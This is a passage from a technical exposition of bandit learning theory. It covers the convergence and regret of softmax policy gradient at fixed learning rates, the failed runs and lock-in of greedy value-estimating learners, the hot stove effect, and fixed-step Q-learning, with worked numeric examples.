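So the factor 1 − π(a), which natural policy gradient had removed, again limits how fast the score can rise. When one action is chosen many times in a row, its score now grows at most like log t, and the other actions keep a total probability of at least a constant times 1/t. The variance is still unbounded, which is further evidence that it did not cause the failures.

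With only two actions, the effect is even stronger. The worse action's reward is always below J, so its score falls each time the learner chooses it.

When rewards have no noise, the repaired rule reaches the best action with probability 1 at any fixed η. Noisy rewards are harder to handle because a good action can return a bad reward. If x = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a single reader who sees headline A and does not click lowers A's score by about 4, which cuts its odds more than fiftyfold. To control this, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* uses a learning rate that is computed from the true mean rewards and shrinks like 1/t in the long run. The baseline must also be the true J, which a real learner could only estimate. The guarantee for fixed learning rates therefore does not cover most real bandits, where rewards are noisy.

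### Why the plain version works at every fixed rate

For a long time the plain version had no satisfactory guarantee either. Classical theory showed that the gradient tends to zero if the learning rate shrinks suitably. But the gradient π(a)(r(a) − J) is also zero when the learner always shows B, so this result doesn't rule out lock-in.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof that softmax policy gradient with a fixed rate converges to the best action with probability 1. Earlier proofs had treated the noise as constant and used a shrinking rate to suppress it. The 2023 paper showed that the noise fades as progress slows, so the rate need not shrink. However, its proof required a very small rate, with a limit of Δ²/(40K^(3/2)) for K actions with rewards between −1 and 1, or about 0.00035 for the two headlines.

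Mei, Dai, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Small steps no more*, removed the limit by proving that softmax policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 for every fixed η. Their proof starts from two lemmas about how often the learner tries each action.

The first lemma is that an action's score stays bounded if the learner tries the action only finitely often. Those tries can move the score only a finite distance. On every other step, the score moves by at most ηπ(a) times the largest possible reward, and the probabilities π(a) have a finite sum by the summability test.

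The second lemma is that the learner never ends up trying only one action forever. Suppose it did, and call that action i. By the first lemma, every other score stays bounded. Each time the learner chooses i, the score of i moves by at most η(1 − π(i)) times the largest reward. Since 1 − π(i) is the total probability of the other actions, which has a finite sum over time, these moves have a finite sum too, and the score of i is also bounded. But if all the scores are bounded, no action's probability can tend to zero, so each action's probabilities have an infinite sum and the learner tries every action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. The argument fails for natural policy gradient because the score of i keeps rising by at least η times the reward each time i is chosen.

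With two actions, the learner therefore tries both for ever, and it remains to show that the drift beats the noise. For the headlines, let z be A's score minus B's. One reader raises z by 2ηΔx(1 − x) on average, with a variance of at most 4η²p_A·x(1 − x). If S is the sum of x(1 − x) over all readers so far, the total drift is 2ηΔS and the accumulated noise has a typical size of at most 2η√(p_A·S). The ratio of drift to noise is then at least

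Δ√(S/p_A),

and η has cancelled out. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the drift overtakes the typical noise once S passes 15. S cannot stop growing, because z would then settle at a finite value and x(1 − x) would stay above zero, which would make S grow after all. So z tends to infinity and x to 1. The learning rate affects how many readers it takes for S to build up, but not the final outcome.

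*Small steps no more* also proves that a learner with three or more actions cannot alternate for ever between two of the worse ones. The proof considers the worst action that the learner keeps trying. The average reward eventually exceeds that action's reward, so the action's score has negative drift and cannot rise without limit. If the learner had given up on the best action, the first lemma would bound the best action's score from below, and the worst action's probability could never exceed some fixed multiple of the best action's. This is impossible, because the worst action's probabilities have an infinite sum and the best action's would have a finite one. The learner therefore keeps trying the best action. The worst action's score then falls towards minus infinity, the average reward rises above that of the next worst, and so on until only the best action is left.

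### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires bounded rewards, a finite number of actions, and mean rewards that all differ. It also requires a bandit that never changes, so it does not cover a site whose readers' tastes shift. The requirement that mean rewards differ looks like the least serious condition. The elimination argument uses it to keep its inequalities strict, and the paper says the result should hold without it. Boundedness may not be essential either. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) studies a continuous-time version of the rule with Gaussian reward noise, which has no upper limit, and also proves convergence to the best arm with probability 1 for every fixed rate.

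A more restrictive assumption is that each action has its own score. A site with thousands of headlines would more likely describe each one by a few features, such as its length or topic, and learn a weight for each feature. Every update then changes the scores of many headlines at once. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* shows that the theorem still holds for some sets of features but not for others.

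One of its examples has four actions with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two features per action:

| Reward | Features, first version | Features, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 8 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 7 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 6 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The two versions are identical except that the middle actions' features are swapped. In the first, exact gradient steps with a suitable fixed rate lead to the best action from any starting point. In the second, from some starting points the learner never converges to the best action at any learning rate, even though it knows all the mean rewards exactly. The best two actions now pull the second weight in opposite directions, so any change that raises the score of the action worth 8 by one point lowers the score of the best action by two. The learner climbs to a local peak with an average reward of 8 and stays locked in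 there permanently, even without noise.

Such peaks cannot occur if the feature vectors satisfy the following condition. Let φₐ be the features of action a and φ* those of the best action. Whenever action i is better than both j and k, the inner product of φᵢ − φⱼ with φ* − φₖ must not be negative, and it must be positive if i is the best action or if j = k. Roughly, a step from a worse action's features towards a better one's must never point away from the best action's features. Under this condition, and again without ties, the learner reaches the best action with probability 1 at any fixed η. The condition always holds when each action has its own separate score. When actions share features, a designer cannot check it in advance, because it depends on the order of the rewards, which the system is supposed to learn.

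Even where the theorem applies, it gives no limit on how long the learner needs. At η = 100, a single click on B from even odds lowers z by 100 and leaves x at about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The probabilities of showing A still have an infinite sum, but no site will have enough readers for A to be likely to appear. *Small steps no more* simulates a four-armed bandit ten times at each learning rate. All the runs at η = 1 and η = 10 converged quickly, while one run at η = 100 and three at η = 1,000 were still far from the best reward after a million steps. Much smaller rates can also cause high regret when there are many actions. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) constructs cases in continuous time where regret grows in proportion to the horizon unless η is of order Δ² or less.

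## How long a wrong choice can last before it is corrected

Softmax policy gradient is certain to find the best action eventually at any fixed learning rate, but this guarantee does not limit how long that takes. A learner that chooses an action with probability p waits 1/p steps on average before it next tries that action. If a site shows headline A to one reader in 100,000, and the story stays up for 10,000 more readers, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will see A.

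Under softmax policy gradient, a single trial also corrects very little. Let x again be the probability of showing A, which 60% of readers click on, while 40% click on B. If x is small and η = 0.1, one click on A raises its odds of being shown by only 22%. If x follows its drift, 1/x falls by about 2ηΔ per reader, where Δ = 0.2 is the difference in click rates. Recovery from a low value x₀ therefore takes roughly 1/(2ηΔx₀) readers, which is about 25,000 from x₀ = 0.001 and 250,000 from x₀ = 0.0001. Linear reward-inaction, following its own drift, would take about 345 readers to go from 0.001 to 0.5. Softmax policy gradient changes probabilities slowly near zero, which prevents permanent lock-in but also makes recovery slow.

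*Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a learner that is guaranteed to settle on the best action eventually but can keep choosing a wrong one for a very long time. It tries each action once and then chooses the one with the best average so far, except that at step t it picks an action at random with probability 1/(t log t). The guarantee holds because these probabilities have an infinite sum, so the learner tries every action infinitely often. But the sum grows so slowly that in the first million steps the learner explores fewer than three times on average, and there is a 6% chance that it never does. In 16% of cases, the first reader to see A does not click and the first to see B does. Without exploration, the site then shows B to everyone else. About one site in a hundred would do this for a million readers. The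 learner's regret is at least of order ΔT/log T, which is hardly better than that of a learner that never improves.

### Regret after success and regret from failed runs

An average loss can come from many runs that each lose a little or from a few that lose almost everything. To tell these apart for softmax policy gradient, Baudry and colleagues start from a simple identity for the probability of choosing the worse of two actions:

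1 − x = x(1 − x) + (1 − x)².

If x = 0.99, nearly all of the 0.01 on the left comes from x(1 − x). If x = 0.01, nearly all of the 0.99 comes from (1 − x)². Multiplying by Δ and adding up over T steps splits the regret in the same way:

regret = Δ · E Σ x(1 − x) + Δ · E Σ (1 − x)².

Baudry and colleagues call the first sum the post-convergence term and the second the failure regret.

The post-convergence term never grows faster than log T, whatever the learning rate. Let θ be the score of the better action, starting at zero, so that the other action's score is always −θ. Each step raises θ by ηΔx(1 − x) on average, so the post-convergence term is the average final value of θ divided by η. The odds x/(1 − x) equal e^(2θ), and on average they rise by no more than a fixed amount per step, so after T steps their average is at most of order T. Since the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the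 logarithm of the average, θ is on average at most about ½ log T. The post-convergence term is therefore at most about log T/(2η), which is smaller for larger learning rates, and any loss that grows faster than log T must come from failed runs.

### Why the threshold lies near Δ

Whether failed runs matter depends on the average of 1/x, the expected wait until the next trial of the better action. Suppose B always gives a reward of 0, while A gives 1 with probability 0.55 and −1 with probability 0.45, so Δ = 0.1. When x is small, each trial of A multiplies 1/x by about e^(−2η) if the reward is 1 and by about e^(2η) if it is −1.

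At η = 0.05 these factors are 0.905 and 1.105, and their average, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.995. At η = 0.2 they are 0.670 and 1.492, and the average is 1.040. A trial of the better action therefore shortens the expected wait at the lower rate and lengthens it at the higher one, because a bad result multiplies the wait by more than a good result divides it by on average. The average factor is exactly 1 when

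η = ½ log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)),

which is 0.1003 here and close to Δ whenever the gap is small.

Baudry and colleagues turned this into a proof for any two actions with rewards between −1 and 1. They showed that 1/x falls on average by at least 2η(1 − x)²(Δ − ηc) per step, where c is a number slightly above 1 if η is small. With even starting odds, 1/x begins at 2, and it can never go below 1. All the average falls together can therefore come to at most 1, which limits the sum of (1 − x)² over any number of steps. If ηc is less than Δ, the whole regret is at most

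log(1 + 4ηΔT)/(2η) + Δ/(2η(Δ − ηc)).

For Δ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and 20,000 steps, this is about 60 + 21 = 81. Choosing at random would lose 1,000.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* also gave a proof of logarithmic regret, under the same very small limit on η as its convergence proof. Baudry and colleagues found that the proof treated two dependent quantities as independent, and they could repair it only for two actions. Their own bound allows far larger learning rates. It extends to rewards with less noise, such as clicks, if Δ in the condition is replaced with Δ divided by the larger click rate. For the headlines with click rates of 60% and 40%, any η up to about 0.27 gives logarithmic regret, compared with 0.00035 under the older condition. The new limit is the same for headlines with click rates of 6% and 4%.

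Baudry and colleagues proved that failed runs can dominate above the threshold. They used the case in which B always gives a reward of 0, so the scores change only when the learner tries A. Once x is below 1/(2T), there is at least an even chance that the learner never tries A again before step T, in which case the run loses about ΔT. How much such runs add to the average loss depends on how likely x is to fall that far.

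- An unlucky streak at the start makes x small, after which each trial of A moves the logarithm of the odds by about 2η, up or down.
- If A then pays −Δ on average over n trials, instead of its true mean Δ, its odds shrink by a factor of about e^(−2ηΔn). It takes about n = log(2T)/(2ηΔ) such trials to bring x below 1/(2T).
- The probability of so misleading a sample is roughly e^(−2Δ²n). With this n, it is of order T^(−Δ/η).

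Multiplying by the loss of ΔT gives regret of order T^(1−Δ/η), apart from logarithmic factors and a small correction to the exponent. Failure is most likely to occur through a sample average of −Δ. A lower average would ruin A's chances in fewer trials but is too rare, and a higher average would have to last too long. The proof also has to ensure that x stays small throughout, which depends on the order of good and bad results. Baudry and colleagues do this with Bertrand's ballot theorem, which gives the probability that the winner of an election leads throughout the count.

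With Δ = 0.1 and T = 20,000, raising η from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces how long the misleading sample has to last from about 1,060 trials to about 106. By the same rough formula, the probability of such a sample rises from less than one in a billion to about one in eight.

Jia and Ouyang derive the same threshold from the average movement of x in continuous time. If both actions have noise with variance 1, x rises on average when it is below a balance point of ½(1 + Δ/η) and falls on average when it is above it. When η is less than Δ, the balance point is greater than 1, so x always rises on average. When η = 5Δ, the balance point is 0.6, and x falls on average whenever it is above that. The noise keeps x from settling at the balance point, but Jia and Ouyang expect such a point to slow convergence.

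### Failed runs in simulation

Baudry and colleagues simulated two actions that each paid 1 or −1, with mean rewards of 0.1 and 0. They ran the learner 10,000 times for 20,000 steps at each of four learning rates, and counted a run as failed if it had lost more than random choice would lose on average. The table gives the percentage of failed runs at three points. The last column is a prediction for 20,000 steps, calculated by multiplying the percentage at 5,000 steps by 4^(−Δ/η), because the theory suggests that the share of failed runs shrinks like T^(−Δ/η).

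| η | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 20,000 steps | Predicted for 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Δ | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 2Δ | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 5Δ | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% | 15.1% |

The prediction fits well at all four rates, including η = Δ, where Baudry and colleagues have a conjecture but no proof. It implies that cutting the share of failed runs to a tenth takes about 3 times as many steps at η = Δ/2, 10 times as many at η = Δ, and 100,000 times as many at η = 5Δ. If the pattern continued, 1.5% of the runs at the highest rate would still count as failures after two billion steps, although every run is certain to succeed eventually.

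At the highest rate, η = 5Δ, 15.5% of runs failed and each lost more than 1,000, which adds more than 155 to the average loss. Judged only on successful runs, this rate would look best, because its post-convergence term is at most about 10, compared with nearly 60 at η = Δ/2.

In a second experiment with ten actions, one had a mean reward of 0.1, one always gave 0, and eight always gave −1. At η = 5Δ, about 30% of the runs failed. The distribution of regret had two separate peaks, one for runs that had found the best action and one for runs that had not, so almost no run had regret close to the average. Average regret grew logarithmically only at the two lowest learning rates, Δ/10 and Δ/5.

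Other bandit algorithms face a similar trade-off between typical and worst results. Baudry and colleagues cite a theorem by Fan and Glynn about learners whose regret stays within a factor of 1 + b of the theoretical minimum on every problem. For these learners, the probability of a loss proportional to T shrinks only about as fast as T^(−(1+b)).

### Why the rate has to fall as actions are added

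A learner choosing among ten actions needs a lower learning rate than one choosing between two. Baudry and colleagues proved this using an easy problem in which the best action always gives a reward of 0 and the other K − 1 always give −Δ. On this problem, the regret of softmax policy gradient is only about log T/η, however many poor actions there are. But Lai and Robbins showed that a learner that does well on every problem must try each poor action at least a certain number of times, because otherwise it would not notice when one of those actions was the best. The minimum total regret therefore grows with K − 1. If η is above a certain multiple of 1/(K − 1), the learner's regret on the easy problem is below this minimum, so there must be another problem on which its regret grows like a power of T.

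This happens because the learner does not explore each action separately. On average, the best action's score moves the same way whether it competes with one inferior action or with many identical ones that have the same total probability. Baudry and colleagues conjectured that the critical learning rate is about 2Δ/K. They proved logarithmic regret for rates up to roughly 2Δ/(K + 2) when all inferior actions are equally bad.

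### Picking a winner at random

Learning rates near 2Δ/K can still fail over very long horizons if some inferior actions are worse than others. Lattimore studied a problem with two good actions, A and B, whose mean rewards differ by a tiny Δ, and many poor actions whose mean rewards are 1 lower than A's. The analysis is in continuous time, like the diffusion estimate for linear reward-inaction.

Let R be the learner's current average regret per step, and π(A) and π(B) the probabilities of the two good actions. On average, A's score gains on B's at the rate

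η · [π(B)Δ + (π(A) − π(B))R].

The first term always favours the better action. The second favours whichever of the two the learner already chooses more often, because both give rewards far above the learner's current average and the more frequent one is reinforced more often. Suppose that the reward is 1 for A, 0.99 for B and 0 for the poor actions, and that π(A) has fallen by chance to 0.04 and π(B) to 0.05. The first term is 0.0005 and the second is −0.0091, so B's lead over A grows even though B is worse.

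This cannot happen with only two actions, because the drift then always favours the better one. It would not happen without noise either, because A and B start level and the first term would put A ahead. With noise, the outcome depends on the size of the early fluctuations. While A's lead over B is small, Lattimore approximates it by a normal distribution. As the learner chooses the poor actions less often, the mean of this distribution grows like 2Δe^(s/2) and its standard deviation like √η · e^(s/2), where s measures how far the process has gone. Both grow at the same rate, so their ratio settles at 2Δ/√η, which determines how often the better action wins.

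For Δ = 0.01, the approximation implies that B wins in about 42% of runs at η = 0.01, 26% at η = 0.001, and 2% at η = 0.0001 (equal to Δ²). The learning rate must therefore be of order Δ², not Δ, for the gap to have much influence on the choice.

By the time the poor actions have almost disappeared, the winner has nearly all the probability. If that is B, the score of A has stayed near zero, where it began, and A has become about as rare as a single poor action. The learner now has a two-action problem with a terrible starting point. Lattimore proved that the regret is then proportional to ΔT if η is above a certain multiple of Δ² and the number of actions is at least a certain multiple of log(T/Δ). (The proof also assumes that η is at most of order 1/K, but Lattimore says that a longer argument would remove this condition.)

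The proof covers only continuous time. Lattimore also simulated the ordinary step-by-step algorithm with Δ = 0.002 and found the same behaviour in 40 runs at each of six learning rates. A simulation with three actions suggested that a single poor action is not enough to cause this behaviour.

### Rates that are safe with many actions

A sufficiently small rate prevents the random choice. Lattimore first proved, in continuous time, that with η at most Δ²/(8 log(2T²)) the regret is of order K log K · log T/η or less. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, extended this to the ordinary algorithm with rewards between 0 and 1. The condition there is

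η ≤ Δ² / (120 · Δmax · log(TK)),

where Δmax is the gap between the best action and the worst. At such rates, the best action's score is very unlikely ever to fall more than one point behind any other score. Its probability then stays above 1/(eK), or about 0.37/K, so the drift towards it never becomes negligible. Apart from logarithmic factors, the dependence on Δ² matches the lower bound in continuous time. Lattimore notes that a weaker condition could suffice for the ordinary algorithm only if it were strangely better behaved than its continuous version.

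This condition makes learning extremely slow. For ten actions with Δ = 0.1, Δmax = 1 and T = 20,000, it requires η below 0.000007. No score can then move by more than 0.14 in the whole run, so no action's probability can rise from its initial 10% to 13%. The constant 120 is probably larger than necessary, but even at η = Δ² = 0.01, successful runs would learn far more slowly than at a rate near Δ.

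In July 2026, Jia and Ouyang proved logarithmic regret for much larger learning rates. In continuous time, with noise of variance 1, their proof covers rates up to 2Δ/K, the limit that Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. For the ordinary algorithm, with rewards between 0 and 1, the result holds at a rate of Δ/(2K).

Jia and Ouyang's bound is compatible with Lattimore's lower bound because the two results concern different horizons. Jia and Ouyang's bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions. For the same ten actions and η = 0.005, the constant is about 7 × 10¹⁴. A learner can lose at most 1 per step in this problem, so the bound is larger than the greatest possible loss until the run has lasted hundreds of trillions of steps. In Lattimore's problem, the number of actions is large compared with log T, so a constant that grows exponentially with that number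 can exceed T. A learner's regret can therefore grow in proportion to time over every horizon that matters and still be logarithmic in the long run.

The requirement that η shrink like 1/K has a similar explanation. When there are many actions with large gaps, Lattimore's condition can permit rates above the limit that Baudry and colleagues derived. But their lower bound applies as T goes to infinity with η held fixed, whereas Lattimore chooses η for a particular T.

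### Choosing a rate without knowing the gap

To guarantee logarithmic regret with two actions, a designer must know Δ, or at least a lower bound on it, when setting the learning rate. But Δ only becomes known as the system learns. If the designer guesses too high, some runs fail for longer than the system will be in use. If the guess is too low, every run learns slowly, since the loss after success is about log T/(2η). A rate ten times smaller than necessary makes that loss roughly ten times larger.

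Baudry and colleagues offer a compromise for two actions that needs only the horizon:

η = √(log T / T).

Setting η = √(log T/T) keeps the regret to order √(T log T) for every gap Δ. If Δ is well above η, the logarithmic bound applies, and log T/η equals √(T log T). If Δ is smaller than that, the learner may choose the worse action at every step, but the resulting regret is only ΔT, which is also at most of order √(T log T). The rule therefore allows lasting lock-in between nearly equal actions but limits the regret it causes over the chosen horizon.

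For T = 20,000 steps, the formula gives a learning rate of η ≈ 0.022. If the gap is 0.1, the regret bound at that rate is about 146, compared with 81 if the designer had known the gap and set η to half of it. For a million steps, the formula gives a rate of 0.0037, so a system meant to run longer has to learn more slowly from the start.

Less is known about problems with more than two actions. Baudry and colleagues proved that η = 1/√T keeps the regret to order K√T if all the inferior actions are equally bad. Jia and Ouyang say that proving a bound for any set of gaps is an open problem.

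The designer of an online-updated system may not know T either. They could let the rate fall over time as √(log t / t), and Baudry and colleagues proved that with two actions this gives nearly the same average regret. In the researchers' simulations, however, results varied widely from run to run, because the rate started too high and some runs reached positions from which they recovered very slowly. In one test with five actions and a gap of 0.25, the rate took about 4,000 steps to fall to the level that suited the problem. The researchers found a rate based on the final horizon more robust. For an unknown T, they suggest the doubling trick, which sets the rate for a short horizon and restarts with a horizon twice as long whenever the current one runs out.

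For problems with many actions, Lattimore suggests a learning rate that increases over time rather than decreases. The rate needs to be tiny mainly at the beginning, when chance could decide which of the good actions the learner settles on. Once the best action has a clear lead, the rate could rise a great deal without much risk. It is hard to know when this has happened, because a clear lead for the wrong action would look the same to the learner.

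## Learners that estimate values: options that are never tried again

Learners that estimate values can stop trying an action completely after a few bad results, whereas softmax policy gradient always leaves every action some chance of being tried. These learners keep a running estimate of the reward each action brings and choose by comparing the estimates. The simplest, the greedy learner, always takes the action with the highest estimate. It then moves that action's estimate a fraction η of the way towards the reward received, like the running click estimate described earlier, and leaves the other estimates unchanged.

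The estimated value of an action therefore stays the same until the learner tries that action. If the estimate is too high, the learner soon tries the action and corrects the error. If it is too low, the learner avoids the action and gets no data that could correct the estimate.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.4, while a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky action is better by Δ = 0.2 on average. The greedy learner starts with the correct estimates, 0.4 and 0.6, so it tries the risky action first.

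With η = 0.1, each failure multiplies the risky estimate by 0.9. Four failures in a row take it from 0.6 to 0.39, just below the safe estimate of 0.4. Because the risky estimate can never exceed 1, nine failures in a row take it below 0.4 from any starting point. The learner then switches to the safe action. The safe estimate stays at 0.4 because the reward never varies, and the risky estimate stays below it because the learner never tries the risky action again.

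The probability of nine failures in a row is 0.4⁹, or about 1 in 3,800. It is the same for every block of nine trials, however many successes came before, so such a run is certain to occur eventually. A smaller η requires a longer run, but the same argument holds for any fixed η, so permanent lock-in has probability 1.

If the estimate is instead the plain average of all past rewards, the learner may never abandon the risky action. The average is at least 0.4 as long as three times the number of successes is at least twice the number of failures. The difference between these two quantities rises by 3 with probability 0.6 and falls by 2 with probability 0.4, so it rises by 1 per trial on average. Because this random walk drifts upward, it may never fall below its starting point. The probability that it ever does is 0.55, of which 0.4 comes from a failure on the first trial.

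The table compares the two kinds of estimate. The waiting times are rough estimates, and the plain average starts with no data.

| Estimate of the risky action | Probability of permanent lock-in | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed η = 0.1 | 1 | after about 90 trials on average |
| Fixed η = 0.05 | 1 | after about 800 trials on average |
| Fixed η = 0.01 | 1 | after something like a billion trials on average |
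| Plain average | 0.55 | almost always within the first few dozen trials |

A plain average is dangerous only while it is based on few trials. If the first ten trials bring six successes, the remaining risk of permanently abandoning the risky action is about 2%. After a hundred trials with sixty successes, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. With a fixed learning rate, the risk per trial never declines. Even so, over 10,000 trials, a learner with η = 0.01 and a good starting estimate will almost certainly keep the risky action, while more than half of the learners with plain averages will have abandoned it. The starting estimate matters because a fixed-rate learner that initially estimates the risky action's value at 0.39 never tries it.

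Building on work by Sarin and Vahid, *Non-Probabilistic Decision Making with Memory Constraints* (Vostroknutov, 2007) proved a general version for any greedy learner whose estimates depend almost entirely on a limited number of recent rewards. A learner with a fixed η meets this condition. At η = 0.1, for example, the latest 44 rewards carry 99% of the weight. Such a learner eventually settles on the action whose *worst* possible reward is highest, regardless of the average rewards. It would settle on the safe 0.4 even if 99% of the risky action's rewards were 1, although nine failures in a row would then have a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸. The proof assumes that the actions' worst rewards all differ and that each starting estimate lies between the action's lowest and highest reward.

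Vostroknutov also gives a rough formula for the waiting time, one divided by the probability that the estimate is below the safe reward. For the risky action at η = 0.1, this is about 25 trials. Vostroknutov notes that the true time is longer, because the formula treats successive estimates as independent when they in fact overlap.

### When the worse action is random too

The learner keeps choosing the safe action because its estimate of that action's value cannot fall. Most real actions have variable rewards, and a fixed learning rate can then let a learner recover from the same kind of error.

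In the two-headline example, readers click A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If bad luck has left A's estimate at 0.2, the greedy learner shows B. At η = 0.1, B's estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.4. Eventually enough readers in a row fail to click that it drops below 0.2, and the learner goes back to A. This takes about 120 readers on average. With a plain average, B's estimate would fluctuate less and less around 0.4, and A might never be shown again.

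A fixed rate keeps the estimates noisy, so a run of bad rewards can make the learner abandon a bad action as well as a good one. Permanent lock-in requires an action whose worst reward is higher than the estimates of all the others, which stay frozen while those actions go untried. Clicks don't meet this condition if the estimates start above 0, because the worst reward is 0 and a fixed rate below 1 never brings an estimate all the way down to 0.

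Recovery can still take too long to matter. At η = 0.01, B's estimate fluctuates much less and would take something like ten billion readers to fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The learner switches headlines only when the current headline's estimate falls below the other's frozen estimate, so each switch freezes an estimate at a lower level than before. Switching again then requires a longer run without clicks, so the learner stays on each headline longer on average. These runs are rarer for A, the better headline, so its stays lengthen faster and the learner gradually shows it more of the time.

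### The hot stove effect

Organisation researchers described frozen estimates long before anyone worried about them in deployed software. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called the result the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on a hot one or a cold one. They used it to explain why people and organisations appear to dislike risk and change. Someone who repeats what has worked will come to avoid risky and new options, because these are the most likely to give a bad first impression.

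In *Adaptive learning and risk taking* (2007), Denrell turned earlier simulations by March into a formal theory. A learner with no dislike of risk can come to prefer a sure reward to an uncertain one with the same average, even if it follows an optimal learning policy, when the uncertain rewards are spread symmetrically around their average. If the uncertain rewards are usually a little above average and occasionally far below it, the learner can come to prefer the uncertain option, because a short sample probably misses the rare bad outcomes. Learners take more risks when they also see what reward the other option would have given, as expected if risk aversion comes from estimates that stop changing once an option is no longer tried.

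*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that sampling an option less after bad results is enough to produce the bias, even if the learner never abandons the option altogether. For example, a firm with a low opinion of one university's graduates may still hire a few of them. In the paper's main example, an option's rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The average of all the rewards then has an expected value of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average.

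This happens because later rewards dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. If the first two rewards average +1, ten more rewards lower the estimate to 2/12, or 0.17, on average. If the first two average −1, the single extra reward raises the estimate only to −2/3 on average.

Denrell proved that the same bias affects estimates with a fixed learning rate. After n further rewards, a fraction (1 − η)ⁿ of an earlier error remains on average. With η = 0.1, an estimate that was 0.1 too high is only 0.035 too high on average after ten more rewards, while one that was 0.1 too low is still 0.09 too low after one more. The bias fades from a plain average as data accumulate, but it persists with a fixed rate because new errors keep arising and the low ones last longer than the high ones.

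Better statistical methods don't entirely solve the problem either. Denrell also considered learners who use Bayes' rule with a correct prior, and so weight each sample correctly. Their beliefs are right on average. But in the normal case, if they sample more after good results, more than half of them end with a belief below the prior average, while a smaller number end far enough above it to balance them.

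Denrell cites evidence that fits the theory from experiments and field data on people and firms, including studies of misplaced distrust and of executives' risk-taking. Online reviews can show a similar pattern. If shoppers avoid products with poor reviews, those products get few new reviews, and an undeserved bad score persists.

### What lasting exploration changes

Q-learning extends value estimates to problems in which an action also affects what happens next. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, the learner updates

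Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If γ = 0, this is the running estimate used above.

Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, studied this rule with a fixed η when a separate, unchanging policy chooses the actions and keeps trying all of them in every situation. Every estimate therefore keeps being updated. For small enough η, the estimates fluctuate around a steady level, as other fixed-rate estimates do, so an early run of bad luck has no permanent effect.

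Here too, the point they hover around is slightly off the true values. If the best action in each situation is unique, the error of the average estimate is

ηB + terms of order η², apart from logarithmic factors,

where B depends on the problem and on the policy that chooses the actions. B is zero if successive observations are independent, but in Q-learning each situation usually depends on the one before. Zhang and Xie tested the formula on two small grid worlds with learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The larger rates converged faster, and the remaining error of the time-averaged estimates was roughly proportional to the rate.

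Because the error is roughly proportional to η, a designer can remove most of it by running two copies of the learner, one with learning rate η and one with 2η. Their averages are off by about ηB and 2ηB, so doubling the first average and subtracting the second cancels the linear term and leaves an error of order η², again apart from logarithms.

These results depend on the separate policy. A system in use normally chooses by its own estimates and explores only a little, because exploration reduces reward. Suppose the greedy learner with the safe and risky actions takes the action that looks worse on 1% of steps. Permanent lock-in is then impossible, but at η = 0.1, a risky estimate that has fallen just below 0.4 needs about two exploratory trials, or some 200 steps, to recover. The learner then returns to the risky action for only 50 steps or so before another bad run. By this rough count,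 it takes the better action about a fifth of the time, for as long as it runs. Vostroknutov proved that as the exploration rate goes to zero, the share of time spent on the action whose worst reward is highest goes to 1. With plain averages, any fixed amount of exploration is enough for the learner to settle on the action with the best average, apart from the exploratory steps themselves.

### Estimates that actions share

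Exploration can also fail when several situations share one estimate, as they do in any system too large to store a separate number for each. An untried option's estimate then still changes, but in response to data about something else.

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example with two paths. The left path goes through B and then D, and gives a reward of +1 on leaving B and −1 on leaving D, for a total of 0. The right path goes through C and then E, and gives −1 on leaving C and +3 on leaving E, for a total of 2. The true future rewards are therefore 0 at B, −1 at D, 2 at C and 3 at E. The learner uses one estimate for both B and E, and another for both C and D.

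Let ρ be the share of trips that go right. Fitting each shared estimate to the data gives

- B and E: 3ρ + 0(1 − ρ) = 3ρ
- C and D: 2ρ − (1 − ρ) = 3ρ − 1

At the fork, the learner compares B with C. B looks better by exactly 1 for every value of ρ, so the learner goes left, even if it has spent half its trips exploring the right path. The high value of E has raised the estimate for B, and the low value of D has lowered the estimate for C. A smaller or shrinking learning rate doesn't help, because the error is in the fitted values.

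### Exploring starts

Monte Carlo exploring starts is one of the simplest methods that keep a separate estimate for every action in every situation. Whether exploration is enough to keep it from settling on the wrong behaviour was a long-standing open question. The learner starts each episode with a random situation and action, so that every combination keeps coming up, and then acts greedily. At the end of the episode, it moves the estimate for the starting pair towards the total reward that followed. In the usual version, each estimate is the plain average of all the totals observed for that pair.

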